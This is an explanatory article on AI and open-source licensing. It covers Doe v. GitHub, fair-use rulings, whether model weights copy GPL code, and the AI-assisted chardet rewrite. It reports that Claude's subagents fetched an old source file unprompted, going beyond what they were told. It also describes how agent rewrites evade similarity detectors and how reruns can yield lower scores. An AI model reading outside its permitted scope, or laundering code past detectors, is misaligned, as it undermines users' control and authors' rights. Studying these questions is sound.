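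A match doesn't prove infringement. The matching code may be too short or too functional for copyright to protect, or the supposed original may have been copied from older code. If copyright does protect the matching code, following the license may be enough. An MIT-licensed function may only need its notice restored, and a GPL function may cause few licensing problems in a program already under the GPL.

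No similarity score marks the legal boundary either, and Xu and colleagues say theirs isn't meant to. US courts can infer copying when someone had access to a work and produced something substantially similar, or when the similarity is too striking to be a coincidence. Training on a program might count as access, which would make it harder to argue that a close match was an accident. A low score doesn't prove that code was written independently. Agents that had the original code open while they rewrote it often produced code with low scores in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026).

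## Does training on open-source code breach its license?

Training on open-source code probably doesn't breach the license in most cases, though no court has ruled on this. The usual licenses permit most of the copying that training involves, and US and EU law may allow it even without a license. A breach is more likely later, when a model outputs someone's code without its notices, or when a company distributes weights that contain some of the code.

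Arguments about this often mix up three legal questions:

- Does a developer need permission to copy code for training?
- Can a model's output infringe the copyright in code it trained on?
- Do the weights contain a copy of that code, or count as a derivative work (a work based on the protected expression of an earlier one)?

The answers can differ. A company might train lawfully and still infringe when its model gives a customer 40 lines of somebody's library.

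### What the licenses already permit

A company that trains a model on a program copies the program when it downloads it, cleans the data and feeds it to the model. Copyright law counts these as copies even if nobody outside the company sees them. Novelists have usually not permitted such copying, but open-source licenses grant broad permission to copy. Version 3 of the GPL lets people copy, change and run a program without conditions as long as they don't pass it on to others. A company that trains on such code and keeps the dataset and the weights on its own servers can reasonably argue that the license allows this.

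The MIT license is slightly more of a problem, because it requires copies to keep its notices, and some developers strip the repetitive notices from the top of source files before training. An author could call that a breach, but would find it hard to show much harm from a missing notice in a private dataset.

People also publish a lot of code without a license, so nobody else has permission to copy it for training. Whether a company can legally train on that code, or on code whose license conditions it has broken, depends on exceptions such as fair use.

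### *Doe v. GitHub*

The best-known lawsuit over AI and open-source code has so far resolved very little about training. In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. The companies had used public GitHub repositories to train Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, and Copilot, a subscription tool that ran on a modified version of it. The programmers alleged that these tools sometimes reproduced code without the author's name, copyright notice or license terms.

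The programmers never claimed that the generated code infringed their copyright, as EFF (2025) points out. (The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, is a digital rights group that supported the companies on appeal.) The programmers relied mainly on Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. This section prohibits intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, such as author names, notices and license terms. It had practical advantages for the programmers, since damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation and most courts don't require the owner to have registered the copyright. They may also have hoped to avoid an argument about fair use, which is a defence to infringement.

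The suit began with many other claims, including breach of the open-source licenses, fraud, unjust enrichment and interference with contracts. District Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of them in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. The programmers hadn't yet shown Copilot copying their own code. Tigar decided they could seek an injunction based on the risk of future copying, but not damages, as Skadden (2023) explains. He relied partly on the allegation that GitHub's research had found Copilot reproducing training code about 1% of the time.

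The programmers filed again with eight claims and some examples. One example appears in an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024). A user gave Copilot the start of a file by the programmer known as Doe 5, which contained one complete software test and the name of the next. Copilot offered a verbatim copy of the second test.

Tigar still rejected the DMCA claim in June 2024, this time for good. He held that the programmers had not properly alleged "identicality", according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case*. As EFF describes this rule, Section 1202 applies when someone removes the information from an existing work, but not when a new work lacks it. Tigar also ruled out unjust enrichment and punitive damages but kept the claim for breach of the open-source licenses, as National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code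 Generator Case* reports. In September 2024 he let the programmers appeal the DMCA ruling before the rest of the case went ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* (2024).

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on September 16, 2026. The panel first found that the programmers had standing, meaning a real enough injury to sue over, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. GitHub's lawyer had argued in February that they lacked standing, according to Courthouse News. As Judge Eric Miller recounts in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code, that this becomes more likely as the model grows, and that it had already reproduced their own code almost word for word.

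But they lost on the meaning of "remove or alter". Suppose one person photocopies a printed program and cuts off the copyright notice, and another writes out the same program from memory and leaves out the notice. Both may have infringed copyright, but only the first has removed a notice. The panel likened Copilot to the second person, because it generates new text that never contained the information. Miller wrote that someone who makes a new work without the information "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything".

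This reading fits the word "remove", and there are good reasons not to stretch the word. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade group that backed the companies. Its *Doe v. Github* (2026) argues that a broader reading would also threaten ordinary people who adapt existing material. But the reasoning depends on the complaint's description of Copilot as a system that learns statistical patterns and predicts likely code. If a later plaintiff could prove that a model had stored a whole file, including its notice, and then produced the file without the notice, calling the output a new work would be less convincing.

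The panel did not decide whether the companies had removed notices from the code before training on it. The programmers made this "input" argument in their appeal brief, saying the companies had stripped the information and trained on exact copies, according to Mealey's *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case* (2025). The argument avoids the problem of new works, because a training file with its header deleted is plainly an existing work with something removed. But the panel treated it as forfeited because the programmers had not properly raised it in the trial court. The complaint "is not about training", according to a statement quoted in Vaughan-Nichols's *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (2026).

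Someone else can still bring that claim, but it may be hard to win. Section 1202 requires the person removing the information to know, or have reason to know, that the removal will help or hide infringement. In a 2025 case about books, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training was fair use and then rejected the authors' Section 1202 claim because there was no infringement to hide. Another California judge recently dismissed a 3D artist's suit over information allegedly removed from training art but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

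### What is left of the case

The Ninth Circuit panel declined to consider training, so CCIA's headline crediting the court with saving AI training goes too far. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, told Vaughan-Nichols that the decision is "very easy to overread" and that generating code may still be infringement. CCIA itself accepts that the ruling is not a blanket defence and that close similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information.

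For open-source authors, the loss is mostly practical. If Copilot reproduces a function from an MIT-licensed library without its notice, the author can no longer rely on the missing notice alone to bring a DMCA claim in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. The author can still sue for infringement, but must generally register a US work first, which few contributors do. The day after the ruling came out, Anthropic cited it against music publishers suing over song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

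The programmers still have two breach-of-contract claims, now back before Tigar in the district court. At least one concerns the open-source licenses. The companies could argue that attribution is a condition of a copyright license and not a promise enforceable in contract. The Decoder reports that Tigar thought earlier cases did not rule out a contract claim, even if the terms were closer to conditions.

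The claim has other difficulties. Federal copyright law can override a state-law claim that is essentially about copying. A California federal judge held that it did not override Reddit's contract claims against Anthropic over training data, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not*. But that decision relied largely on Reddit's user agreement and its technical safeguards against copying, and an MIT notice in a public repository is much weaker evidence that anyone agreed to a contract. GitHub's terms of service also give it separate permission to store and analyze users' code to run and improve the service. Even if the programmers overcome these obstacles, they will have to put a dollar value on the missing credit for software they gave away.

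### If training is fair use

A copyright license can't restrict fair use, so if a US court decides that training on public code is fair use, a company can train on that code without following the license. This would be true of the MIT license, the GPL, and a custom license that prohibits AI training. A contract might still restrict a company that had agreed to it, for instance by signing up to a website. The ruling would cover only the training, so a company whose model reproduced GPL code for a customer could still infringe copyright.

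US courts decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. They focus most on whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose, and whether it replaces the original in the market.

In June 2025, two California judges ruled days apart on whether training AI models on books is fair use. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was highly transformative and therefore fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought that a model could seriously harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, and that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. Alsup had dismissed this worry, comparing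 it to a complaint that teaching children to write creates more competition. In Senate testimony, law professor Edward Lee (2025) agreed with both judges that training has a transformative purpose, but acknowledged that the question is hard.

The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence had used short summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, to train a competing legal search tool, and the court held that this was not fair use. The court emphasized that the case did not involve generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports, but lawyers expect AI companies' opponents to test how far its reasoning extends.

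None of these rulings settles the matter for code. Alsup and Chhabria are trial judges, so other judges don't have to follow them. Alsup's case settled, so there will be no appeal. The authors suing Meta have asked Chhabria for permission to take the question to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The Third Circuit's decisions don't bind courts in California, where programmers sued GitHub. In the music publishers' case, both sides had asked for a ruling on fair use, and a hearing was set for October 21, 2026.

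Code also differs from books in ways that matter for fair use. Programs are functional, which usually makes copying them easier to justify. AI developers can lawfully download public repositories, so they avoid the problem Anthropic had with pirated books. And because the code is free, its authors will have difficulty showing lost license fees.

Open-source developers' best argument is probably Chhabria's argument about market harm. A coding model can write a substitute for a library it learned from, and a company that sells the library under a second, paid license could lose customers. *Ross* supports this argument a little, because it involved a product that competed with the source of its training material. A general-purpose model trained on public code seems more likely than not to qualify for fair use, but a tool trained on one company's code to replace that code might not.

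### The EU's exception for data mining

EU law deals with training more directly. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, which means analyzing material automatically to find patterns. Unlike a separate exception for research organizations, it explicitly extends to computer programs. Copyright holders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and for material online they have to do this in a machine-readable way.

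Some scholars doubt that legislators in 2019 meant to include generative AI. The EU's later AI Act implies they did, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

An ordinary GPL or MIT notice doesn't appear to be an opt-out, because the directive requires an express reservation and these notices set out what people may do with the code without mentioning data mining. So a company can probably train on most open-source code in the EU without relying on the license. A project in the EU can change this result by publishing a valid opt-out, but an American project can't cancel fair use by objecting to it.

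The exception allows copying and adapting code for mining, but it gives no one the right to pass that code on to users. It does not cover a German customer who receives a near-copy of a GPL function from a coding assistant.

### Must a model trained on GPL code be under the GPL?

Some supporters of copyleft argue that because training turns the code into weights, the weights are a work based on the code. Anyone who distributes weights trained on GPL code would then breach the license unless they release the weights under the GPL and provide the source, which might include the training data.

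The argument relies on an everyday meaning of "derive". In copyright law, a derivative work has to take protected expression from the original, and learning from a work or depending on it isn't enough. In *Oracle v. Rimini*, a software case Fenwick describes, a trial judge held that Rimini's programs were derivative works because they interacted with Oracle's software and were usable only with it, but the Ninth Circuit threw out that ruling. Chhabria addressed model weights in 2023, when he called the idea that Meta's models were themselves derivative works of the authors' books "nonsensical".

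If a program had only a faint, general influence on a model's weights, its author has little basis for a claim. But models memorize some programs. The U.S. Copyright Office said in a 2025 draft report that weights may count as a copy of a work if the model has retained substantial protected expression from it. On that view, whether the weights copy a program would depend on evidence of what the model retained from it. Two European courts have disagreed about how to approach that question.

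In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT produce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court concluded that the weights contained the lyrics, even though they existed there only as numbers spread through the model. It reasoned that something can be a copy even if people need a machine to perceive it, as with a compressed music file. The court thought the data-mining exception could cover the copying needed to assemble a training set, but not lyrics that remained in the finished model. OpenAI could appeal.

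A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available there. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but she held that the model's weights weren't copies because they had never stored Getty's photographs. The court gave Getty permission to appeal.

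The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA had shown the model reproducing particular lyrics, while Getty didn't argue that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. A court could accept both results by holding that a model contains the works it can reproduce but isn't a copy of everything it trained on. That seems the most sensible reading, though it leaves open how much prompting is fair before the words in the output come from the user rather than the weights.

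On that reading, the copyright holders of some GPL projects have a serious claim. Certain Claude models rebuilt a few public projects from descriptions with up to 98% overlap, which is hard to explain unless the weights contain most of the original text. If any of those projects were under the GPL, a court that followed the Munich court could find that the weights include a copy of a GPL program.

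This still wouldn't put many models under the GPL. Anthropic and OpenAI don't distribute the weights of their main commercial models, and the GPL allows private copies. The Munich reasoning is therefore weaker against a closed model that memorized GPL code than it was for song lyrics, because the songwriters had given OpenAI no such permission. The Affero GPL, a stricter relative, also gives rights to people who use a modified program over a network, but the program's copyright holder would have to show that a model is a modified version of it. The theory is strongest against companies that publish their weights, so it would mainly burden the developers who share the most.

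Most of these developers also couldn't comply by switching to the GPL. Their training data contains code under many licenses, some of which are incompatible. For example, a work that combines code under GPL version 2 only with code under GPL version 3 only can't satisfy both licenses. A court that finds a GPL violation normally awards damages or orders the company to stop distributing, rather than changing the license on the company's work. The company can then remove the code or retrain the model. Some license drafters have concluded that copyleft won't apply to models unless its terms mention them, and have started writing new terms.

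## Can rewriting a program with AI remove its copyleft license?

A program rewritten with AI is probably free of the original's copyleft license if it contains none of the original's protected expression, because the license covers only copies and derivative works. But no court has ruled on a rewrite by AI. The best-known example, a Python library called chardet, shows how hard it can be to establish what a model copied from the original.

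### The chardet rewrite

Computers store text as numbers, and different systems have used different numbers for the same characters. The chardet library guesses which of these encodings a file uses. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by translating Mozilla's C++ detector into Python, and released it under the LGPL. Pilgrim withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. It now gets more than 130 million downloads a month.

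Blanchard had wanted a different license for years. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library, which comes with Python, but its license, the LGPL, ruled it out. In 2021 Blanchard complained that the project had no way to relicense the code, adding, "Believe me, if we could, I would" (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

In late February 2026, Blanchard had Anthropic's Claude write a replacement, which took about five days. According to Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, the same job would have taken months by hand at best. On his phone, he typed a list of requirements that included keeping the name and public interface and using no GPL or LGPL code. Claude then worked from a design document in an empty repository. Version 7.0.0 came out on March 2 under the MIT license, as a drop-in replacement for the old library.

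The new version was much faster, though accounts differ on how much. The correct figures for 7.0.0 are in the original release notes in chardet's *Changelog* (2026), which give 41 times the speed of version 6.0.0 when compiled with mypyc and 28 times in plain Python. The PyPI page for *chardet-rust*, an unofficial fork, gives 43 times on a larger set of test files, and chardet's documentation gives 47 times for a later version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports 48 times, which the release notes don't support.

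Two days after the release, Pilgrim reappeared on the project's issue tracker to say that the maintainers had no right to change the license. He argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference because the maintainers "had ample exposure to the originally licensed code". He added that using a code generator gave them no extra rights.

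*Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, a post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes Blanchard's reply at length. Blanchard admitted that he hadn't met the clean-room requirement to keep people who knew the old code away from the new code. But he called that separation "a means to an end, not the end itself". The end was code that didn't derive from the original, and he thought he could show that by measurement. The plagiarism detector JPlag had found at most 1.29% similarity between version 7.0.0 and the previous release, while most earlier releases had scored above 80% against their predecessors.

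Neither side has given way. On March 24 Blanchard moved the project from MIT to 0BSD, a permissive license that doesn't even require a notice, to sidestep the question of whether anyone can own AI-written code. A later edition of chardet's *Changelog* (2026) applies 0BSD to every 7.x release. The chardet-rust fork, which descends from the same rewrite, carries the LGPL. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, posting as bkuhn, said he was leading an analysis that would take a long time, and that anyone using chardet commercially should call a lawyer in the meantime. The Conservancy doesn't appear to have published the analysis yet. As of June, Hatta knew of no lawsuit. Other projects have also started to worry about such rewrites. One is Asahi Linux, which moved from MIT to the GPL in November, as Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports.

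### Access, similarity and the clean room

To win an infringement case in the US, Pilgrim would have to prove that he owns copyright in part of the old program and that the new program copies protected expression from that part. Courts usually infer copying from access and similarity. Access is easy to prove here, since the code was public and Blanchard had worked on it for over a decade. But access isn't enough, because someone who knows a program well can still write a different one. The Ninth Circuit used to accept weaker similarity where the evidence of access was strong, but it abandoned that rule in 2020 in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven".

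To infringe, a rewrite must be substantially similar to the original in expression that copyright protects. The leading software case is *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai copied code from a Computer Associates program into an Altai product, where it made up about 30% of the code. When Altai's managers found out, they locked the copied code away and assigned eight programmers who had never worked on the product to rewrite it. The rewrite took about six months. Altai had to pay damages for the first version, but the court held that the rewritten version did not infringe.

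The court used a three-step test. It broke the original program down into levels, from its overall purpose through its modules to individual lines. At each level it filtered out what copyright doesn't protect, which includes ideas, choices that efficiency dictates, features that other software or hardware requires, and material in the public domain. Then it compared what was left with the new program. Most of the remaining similarities, such as lists of parameters, were functional, obvious or in the public domain.

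Altai's eight programmers worked in something close to a clean room. Independent creation is a complete defence to a claim of copying, so if two programs turn out alike, a company with a clean room can show that its programmers never saw the original. Copyright law doesn't require a clean room, and a company doesn't need this defence if the programs have no protected expression in common. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), engineers repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing an emulator. The Ninth Circuit found this to be fair use, and the emulator Connectix sold contained none of Sony's protected code. Blanchard is in a better position than Connectix was on this point, because the LGPL lets anyone copy and read the code.

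Pilgrim is wrong if he means that exposure alone turns a rewrite into a derivative work. Exposure does matter as evidence, because if someone finds a protected similarity in chardet 7, Blanchard will struggle to call it a coincidence. His wish to escape the LGPL doesn't make the rewrite unlawful either.

EU law also permits some rewrites. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright in a program doesn't extend to its functionality, its programming language or its data file formats. World Programming had studied how SAS's software behaved and written a program to do the same things.

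### One function rewritten three ways

Suppose an LGPL library contains this Python function, which guesses whether a data file separates its columns with commas, semicolons or tabs:

```python
def guess_separator(text):
    # Real tables repeat themselves; prose doesn't.
    best, best_score = ",", 0
    for mark in [",", ";", "\t"]:
        counts = [line.count(mark) for line in text.splitlines()[:20]]
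        usual = max(set(counts), key=counts.count)
        score = usual * counts.count(usual)
        if score > best_score:
            best, best_score = mark, score
    return best
```

For each candidate, the function counts how often it occurs on each of the first 20 lines and finds the most common count. It multiplies that count by the number of lines that have it to get a score, then picks the candidate with the highest score.

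Suppose a company renames the function and all its variables, deletes the comment and ships the result in a closed-source product. JPlag would still report a nearly perfect match. The company could argue that ten lines contain too little protected expression, since anyone may use the scoring method. That argument might work for one function, but it would almost certainly fail for a whole file of them, and the company would then have to follow the LGPL.

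In a close port, the company asks a model to translate the function into JavaScript line by line. Little of the text survives, but US copyright law lists translation as an example of a derivative work. A court would exclude the scoring method and any steps that every version needs, which might leave nothing to protect in a function this small. If the company ported the whole library, it would also copy hundreds of decisions about how to divide up the work and what each part passes to the next, and a court is much more likely to protect those.

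Chardet began as a port of this kind. Blanchard says it inherited the LGPL from Mozilla's code. Willison says that code was under the Mozilla Public License, but the *COPYING* (2016) file of uchardet, a sister project, gained the GPL and LGPL texts as well, so several licenses may have been available. Either way, writing new Python didn't free Pilgrim from Mozilla's terms.

In a **reimplementation from the interface and tests**, a programmer who has never seen the library receives the function's name, one sentence about what it takes and returns, and 50 sample files with the right answers. The programmer writes a function that splits each file on every candidate delimiter and picks the one that gives rows of equal length. The new function has the same name and passes the same tests, but it takes nothing that copyright clearly protects, so the company can use any license it likes. Even if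 the programmer had happened to use the original scoring method, that would be independent creation.

Some details may match even then. If a sample file switches from commas to semicolons after line 20 and the expected answer is a comma, the new function will probably need a similar cutoff. A court should exclude that similarity when comparing the programs, because compatibility requires it.

If a model does the programmer's job, its output matters more than what the process is called. A model trained on the library might reproduce the ten lines, including the remark about prose. The company would then have a plain copy, even if it had given the model only the interface and the tests.

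Blanchard was aiming for a reimplementation, but both he and Claude knew the original.

### What Blanchard and Claude had seen

Blanchard says he used Claude partly because he had known the old design for so long. If he had written the new code himself, he might have copied the old code without realizing it, which US courts still treat as copying. But he chose the new architecture and reviewed everything Claude produced. The news article *AI can rewrite open source code but can it rewrite the license* (2026) suggests that this involvement could affect whether chardet 7 counts as a wholly new work.

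It could, if his choices carried over protected parts of the old design. Otherwise his knowledge shouldn't count against him. Willison recalls a comment that it would be absurd if years of volunteer maintenance barred someone from writing another encoding detector.

Blanchard's first account of the process was also inaccurate. He wrote that he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree". Willison then noticed in the published plan that Claude had consulted an old file called `charsets.py`, which lists encodings and their properties. Blanchard went through the session transcripts and found more. These were the main files:

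| Old file | Why Claude read it | What Claude used | Who wrote the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `charsets.py` | Blanchard told it to | The era to which each encoding belongs | Blanchard (all 9 commits) |
| `create_language_model.py` | Blanchard told it to | Character substitutions for older encodings | Blanchard (all 31 commits) |
| `languages.py` | Blanchard told it to | Which encodings go with which languages | Mostly Blanchard (14 of 17 commits) |
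| `universaldetector.py` | Claude's subagents fetched it unprompted | A threshold of 0.20, a table of renamed encodings and the behavior of some options | Mostly Blanchard (510 of 567 lines) |

The last file is the most serious. Subagents, extra copies of the model that handle parts of a task, read all 567 lines, which include design patterns that go back to Mozilla. Claude had written the detection engine two days earlier and was now adding compatibility with the old options. According to Blanchard, the transcripts show that Claude never opened the files that did most of the detecting. In *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite*, the blogger tuananh (2026) says that the maintainers prompted the AI with the original LGPL code, which is true of a few supporting files but apparently not of the detection engine.

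Blanchard owns the copyright in what he wrote for the old version, so he can reuse it on any terms. However, his figures for who wrote `universaldetector.py` are less reliable than they look, because they come from the `git blame` command, which credits each line to whoever last changed it. If Blanchard had renamed a variable in a line Pilgrim wrote, the line would count as Blanchard's.

Claude had also learned about chardet in training. Willison considered this very likely but impossible to confirm. Blanchard then asked Claude to describe the library from memory, and it gave a detailed account of the architecture. It explained how the old code classified and stepped through bytes, but it left out several components, got a formula wrong and invented names for three internal states. Zoë Kooyman, executive director of the Free Software Foundation, objected that there is "nothing 'clean'" about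 a model that has ingested the code it is reimplementing.

That is a fair description of the process. A developer can keep old files out of an agent's workspace but can't remove them from the model's training data. The description doesn't settle whether any of the old expression reached the new code. Blanchard seems to have used Claude Opus 4.6. When Ding and colleagues had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 rebuild public projects, Opus 4.6 reproduced far less of the original code. Someone who repeats Blanchard's process with a newer model could therefore end up with much more of the original, even if they keep the old files out of the workspace.

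### The same name, interface and tests

Keeping the old name caused much of the anger. Corbet thought far fewer people would have disapproved if Blanchard had published a new module called, say, "detectchar". ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that independent code "deserves an independent identity", and that Blanchard kept the name because the trust built up over years was worth more than the code.

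Blanchard accepts that a new name would have avoided most of the controversy. He kept the old one so that existing users would get the faster version without switching packages. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) sees a risk in this, because companies that update their dependencies automatically may have put code of uncertain status into their products without knowing it.

None of this makes the code a derivative work. Copyright doesn't protect names, and Heather Meeker treats the issue as one of trademark in *The Chardet Controversy*. Trademarks tell people where a product comes from, and Meeker suggests that after so many years Blanchard may effectively control this one. Calling the release version 7 makes it awkward to insist that it is unrelated to version 6, but a court would still have to compare the code.

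The interface gives Pilgrim a slightly stronger argument. Programs that call chardet rely on the names of its functions and options, so a drop-in replacement has to repeat them. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Google had copied about 11,500 lines that declared the functions of Java, a programming platform. The Supreme Court assumed that copyright could protect those lines but held that copying them was fair use. Chardet's public interface is tiny by comparison, and most of it is plainly functional.

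Blanchard also tested the new version on chardet's collection of test files. Running a program on a file and checking the answer doesn't copy anything into the program. But if a rewrite includes the old project's test code, that code keeps its old license, even if the library itself doesn't. According to Debian, the project collected its sample files from random places over the years, and most lack detailed copyright information. The files include other people's web pages, which neither Pilgrim nor Blanchard could license.

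### What similarity scores can prove

JPlag's 1.29% is its maximum score, which is roughly the share of the new program that matches something in the old one. The average score of 0.04% is misleadingly low because version 6.0.0, which is mostly generated tables, contains about 70 times as much code as the new program. The average similarity between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 was only 3.3%, even though 6.0.0 kept the detection code from 5.2.0.

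Blanchard published all three matches behind the 1.29% figure. They are import statements, the setup of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes whose pattern happens to resemble unrelated settings. None of it looks protectable by copyright. A second tool, Copydetect, found some overlap in how the two versions count null bytes and in a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard attributes this overlap to the problem itself and to facts about Unicode.

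These results make a renamed copy very unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence that the structure wasn't copied. Corbet points out that a Lisp translation of chardet would also score low, and that most people would still consider it derived from the original.

To test how weak the evidence from similarity scores is, Moumoula and colleagues gave AI agents six copyleft Python projects and asked them to rewrite each from scratch, with the original code available in the workspace. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 had less than 25% similarity to the original on JPlag, and 22 scored no higher than 10.5%, the highest similarity found between rewrites of unrelated projects. Chardet's score falls in the same range, so it fits both independently written code and a rewrite by an agent with access to the original.

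The similarity scores also varied between attempts. When Claude rewrote a project called Algo three times with the same prompt, the results scored 48%, 2% and 39%. In every combination of project and agent tested, at least one of three attempts scored below 25%. A typical first draft took half an hour, so a developer could easily run an agent three times and publish only the version with the lowest score, though nothing suggests that Blanchard did this.

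Subtler traces didn't distinguish the rewrites from independently written programs. The rewrites shared many more outside libraries, unusual constants and configuration names with the originals than unrelated projects did. But programs that one of the researchers had written for the same tasks, without copying from the originals, shared about as many. Any face-swapping tool, for example, is likely to use the same few image libraries.

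Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Launder-Bench*, also found that AI rewriting leaves little for detectors to use. Their agent described what each part of a public project did, lost access to the original, and rebuilt the project from the descriptions. The best detector they could run on the full benchmark scored 0.66 at telling whether two projects had a common origin, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Given 20 candidates, it ranked the true original first 22% of the time. In only 1% of cases, it both ranked the original first and scored it as more similar than independent projects in the same field.

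Hu and colleagues call these rewrites "derived" and the process "laundering". They use "derived" to describe how the code was produced, which differs from the term's meaning in copyright law. An agent that works from a description of a program's behavior, without seeing the source, does roughly what a clean-room team does, and a court might well find the result lawful. A detector's failure to trace a rewrite therefore doesn't show that infringement has gone undetected.

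Moumoula and colleagues conclude that a record of the process is better evidence than a score. By that standard, Blanchard's transcripts are his best evidence, even though they contradicted his first account.

### How lawyers and critics read the case

Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for requiring chardet 7 to be under the LGPL. He wrote that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified "persistence of copyrightable expressive material" from earlier versions or proposed another workable theory. He added that this was not legal advice. In a Fedora Linux mailing-list discussion that Ben Beasley (2026) started, Fontana was more doubtful about putting an MIT license on code that was almost entirely AI-generated. Beasley, who packages chardet for Fedora, planned to stay on version 6.0.0 for now.

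Fontana says that the people who claim something from the old version survives in the new one haven't identified what it is, though he doesn't claim that nothing survives.

Meeker, an open-source licensing lawyer, thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright and calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen. She suggests that AI can help by acting as a neutral party between whoever writes the specification and whoever reimplements the program, but it is hard to accept a model as neutral when it can describe the original from memory. She is more persuasive in her practical objection that a company that rewrites a library to avoid copyleft has to maintain the result and convince other people to trust it, which usually costs more than following the license. Chardet avoided both problems because its own maintainer did the rewrite.

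On the other side, tuananh says that a model that learned from LGPL code arguably produces derivative works when it rewrites that code. But learning from code isn't enough to make the result a derivative work, which is also the difficulty with the claim that model weights are derivative works.

Hatta argues more convincingly that copyright can also protect a program's structure, and that courts haven't settled how to separate functional structure from expressive structure. A rewrite could keep a distinctive structure while sharing almost no text with the original, and JPlag might not detect the similarity.

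Blanchard answers that the structure changed too. The old version ran dozens of components called probers in parallel, each keeping its own running score, and picked the one with the highest confidence. The new one sends the text through 12 stages in sequence, each of which either settles the answer or narrows the list of candidates. He also found that independent detectors from Google and Firefox use the same basic techniques as the new version, which suggests that the problem requires them. The German lawyer Chan-jo Jun had argued for comparing architectures as well as text. According to Blanchard, Jun accepted that a genuinely new architecture could make relicensing legal.

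On the published evidence, Fontana's side has the stronger case. Critics are more likely to find surviving expression in the tables than in the detection engine. Anyone can use individual facts about encodings, but copyright can protect a creative selection or arrangement of facts. Pilgrim would still have to overcome Blanchard's claim to have compiled most of the tables himself.

### What a court would need to decide

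Pilgrim would first have to establish what he owns. Chardet began as a translation of Mozilla's code, so he has no claim to what he took from it, and other people have replaced most of his code. In version 6.0.0, `git blame` attributes 1,207 lines to him, which is probably an undercount. The court would then have to exclude the parts of those lines that copyright doesn't protect. That could be a lot, because much of chardet consists of methods, statistics and facts about encodings.

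Expert witnesses would then compare what remained with chardet 7. If they found no substantial similarity, Pilgrim would lose, and the court would have no reason to rule on the training data, the old files that Claude read or the lack of a clean room.

Those issues would matter if the experts found matching code. If a distinctive 60-line routine appeared in both versions, and the transcripts showed that Claude had never opened the old file, the court would have to decide whether a model's training counts as access to the original. In this case, Blanchard has conceded that Claude trained on chardet, and he knew the code himself. Access could be much harder to prove against someone with no ties to the project who had used a model with secret training data.

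Blanchard could also claim fair use, and he cites *Google v. Oracle* as a fallback. But Google used the Java declarations to build a new platform for smartphones, whereas chardet 7 replaces the old chardet for the same users. That difference would count against him, though it might matter less because both versions are free.

The outcome would also depend on how much of the program infringed. If only a single table or routine did, Blanchard could quickly replace it and keep the permissive license on the rest. If the court found that the program's overall structure came from protected parts of the old one, all of the 7.x releases would have been subject to the LGPL from the start, and companies that shipped them without following its terms would have infringed too.

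## What is a license still good for when code is cheap to rewrite?

If courts accept AI rewrites as free of the original license, a license will in practice bind only people who find following it easier than replacing the program. Copyleft would then do little to protect small, stable libraries, which an agent can now rewrite in days. Much less would change for a project like the Linux kernel, where writing the code is a small part of the work of producing and maintaining it. AI can also reduce many maintainers' income even when everyone follows the license.

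### Predictions that licensing is over

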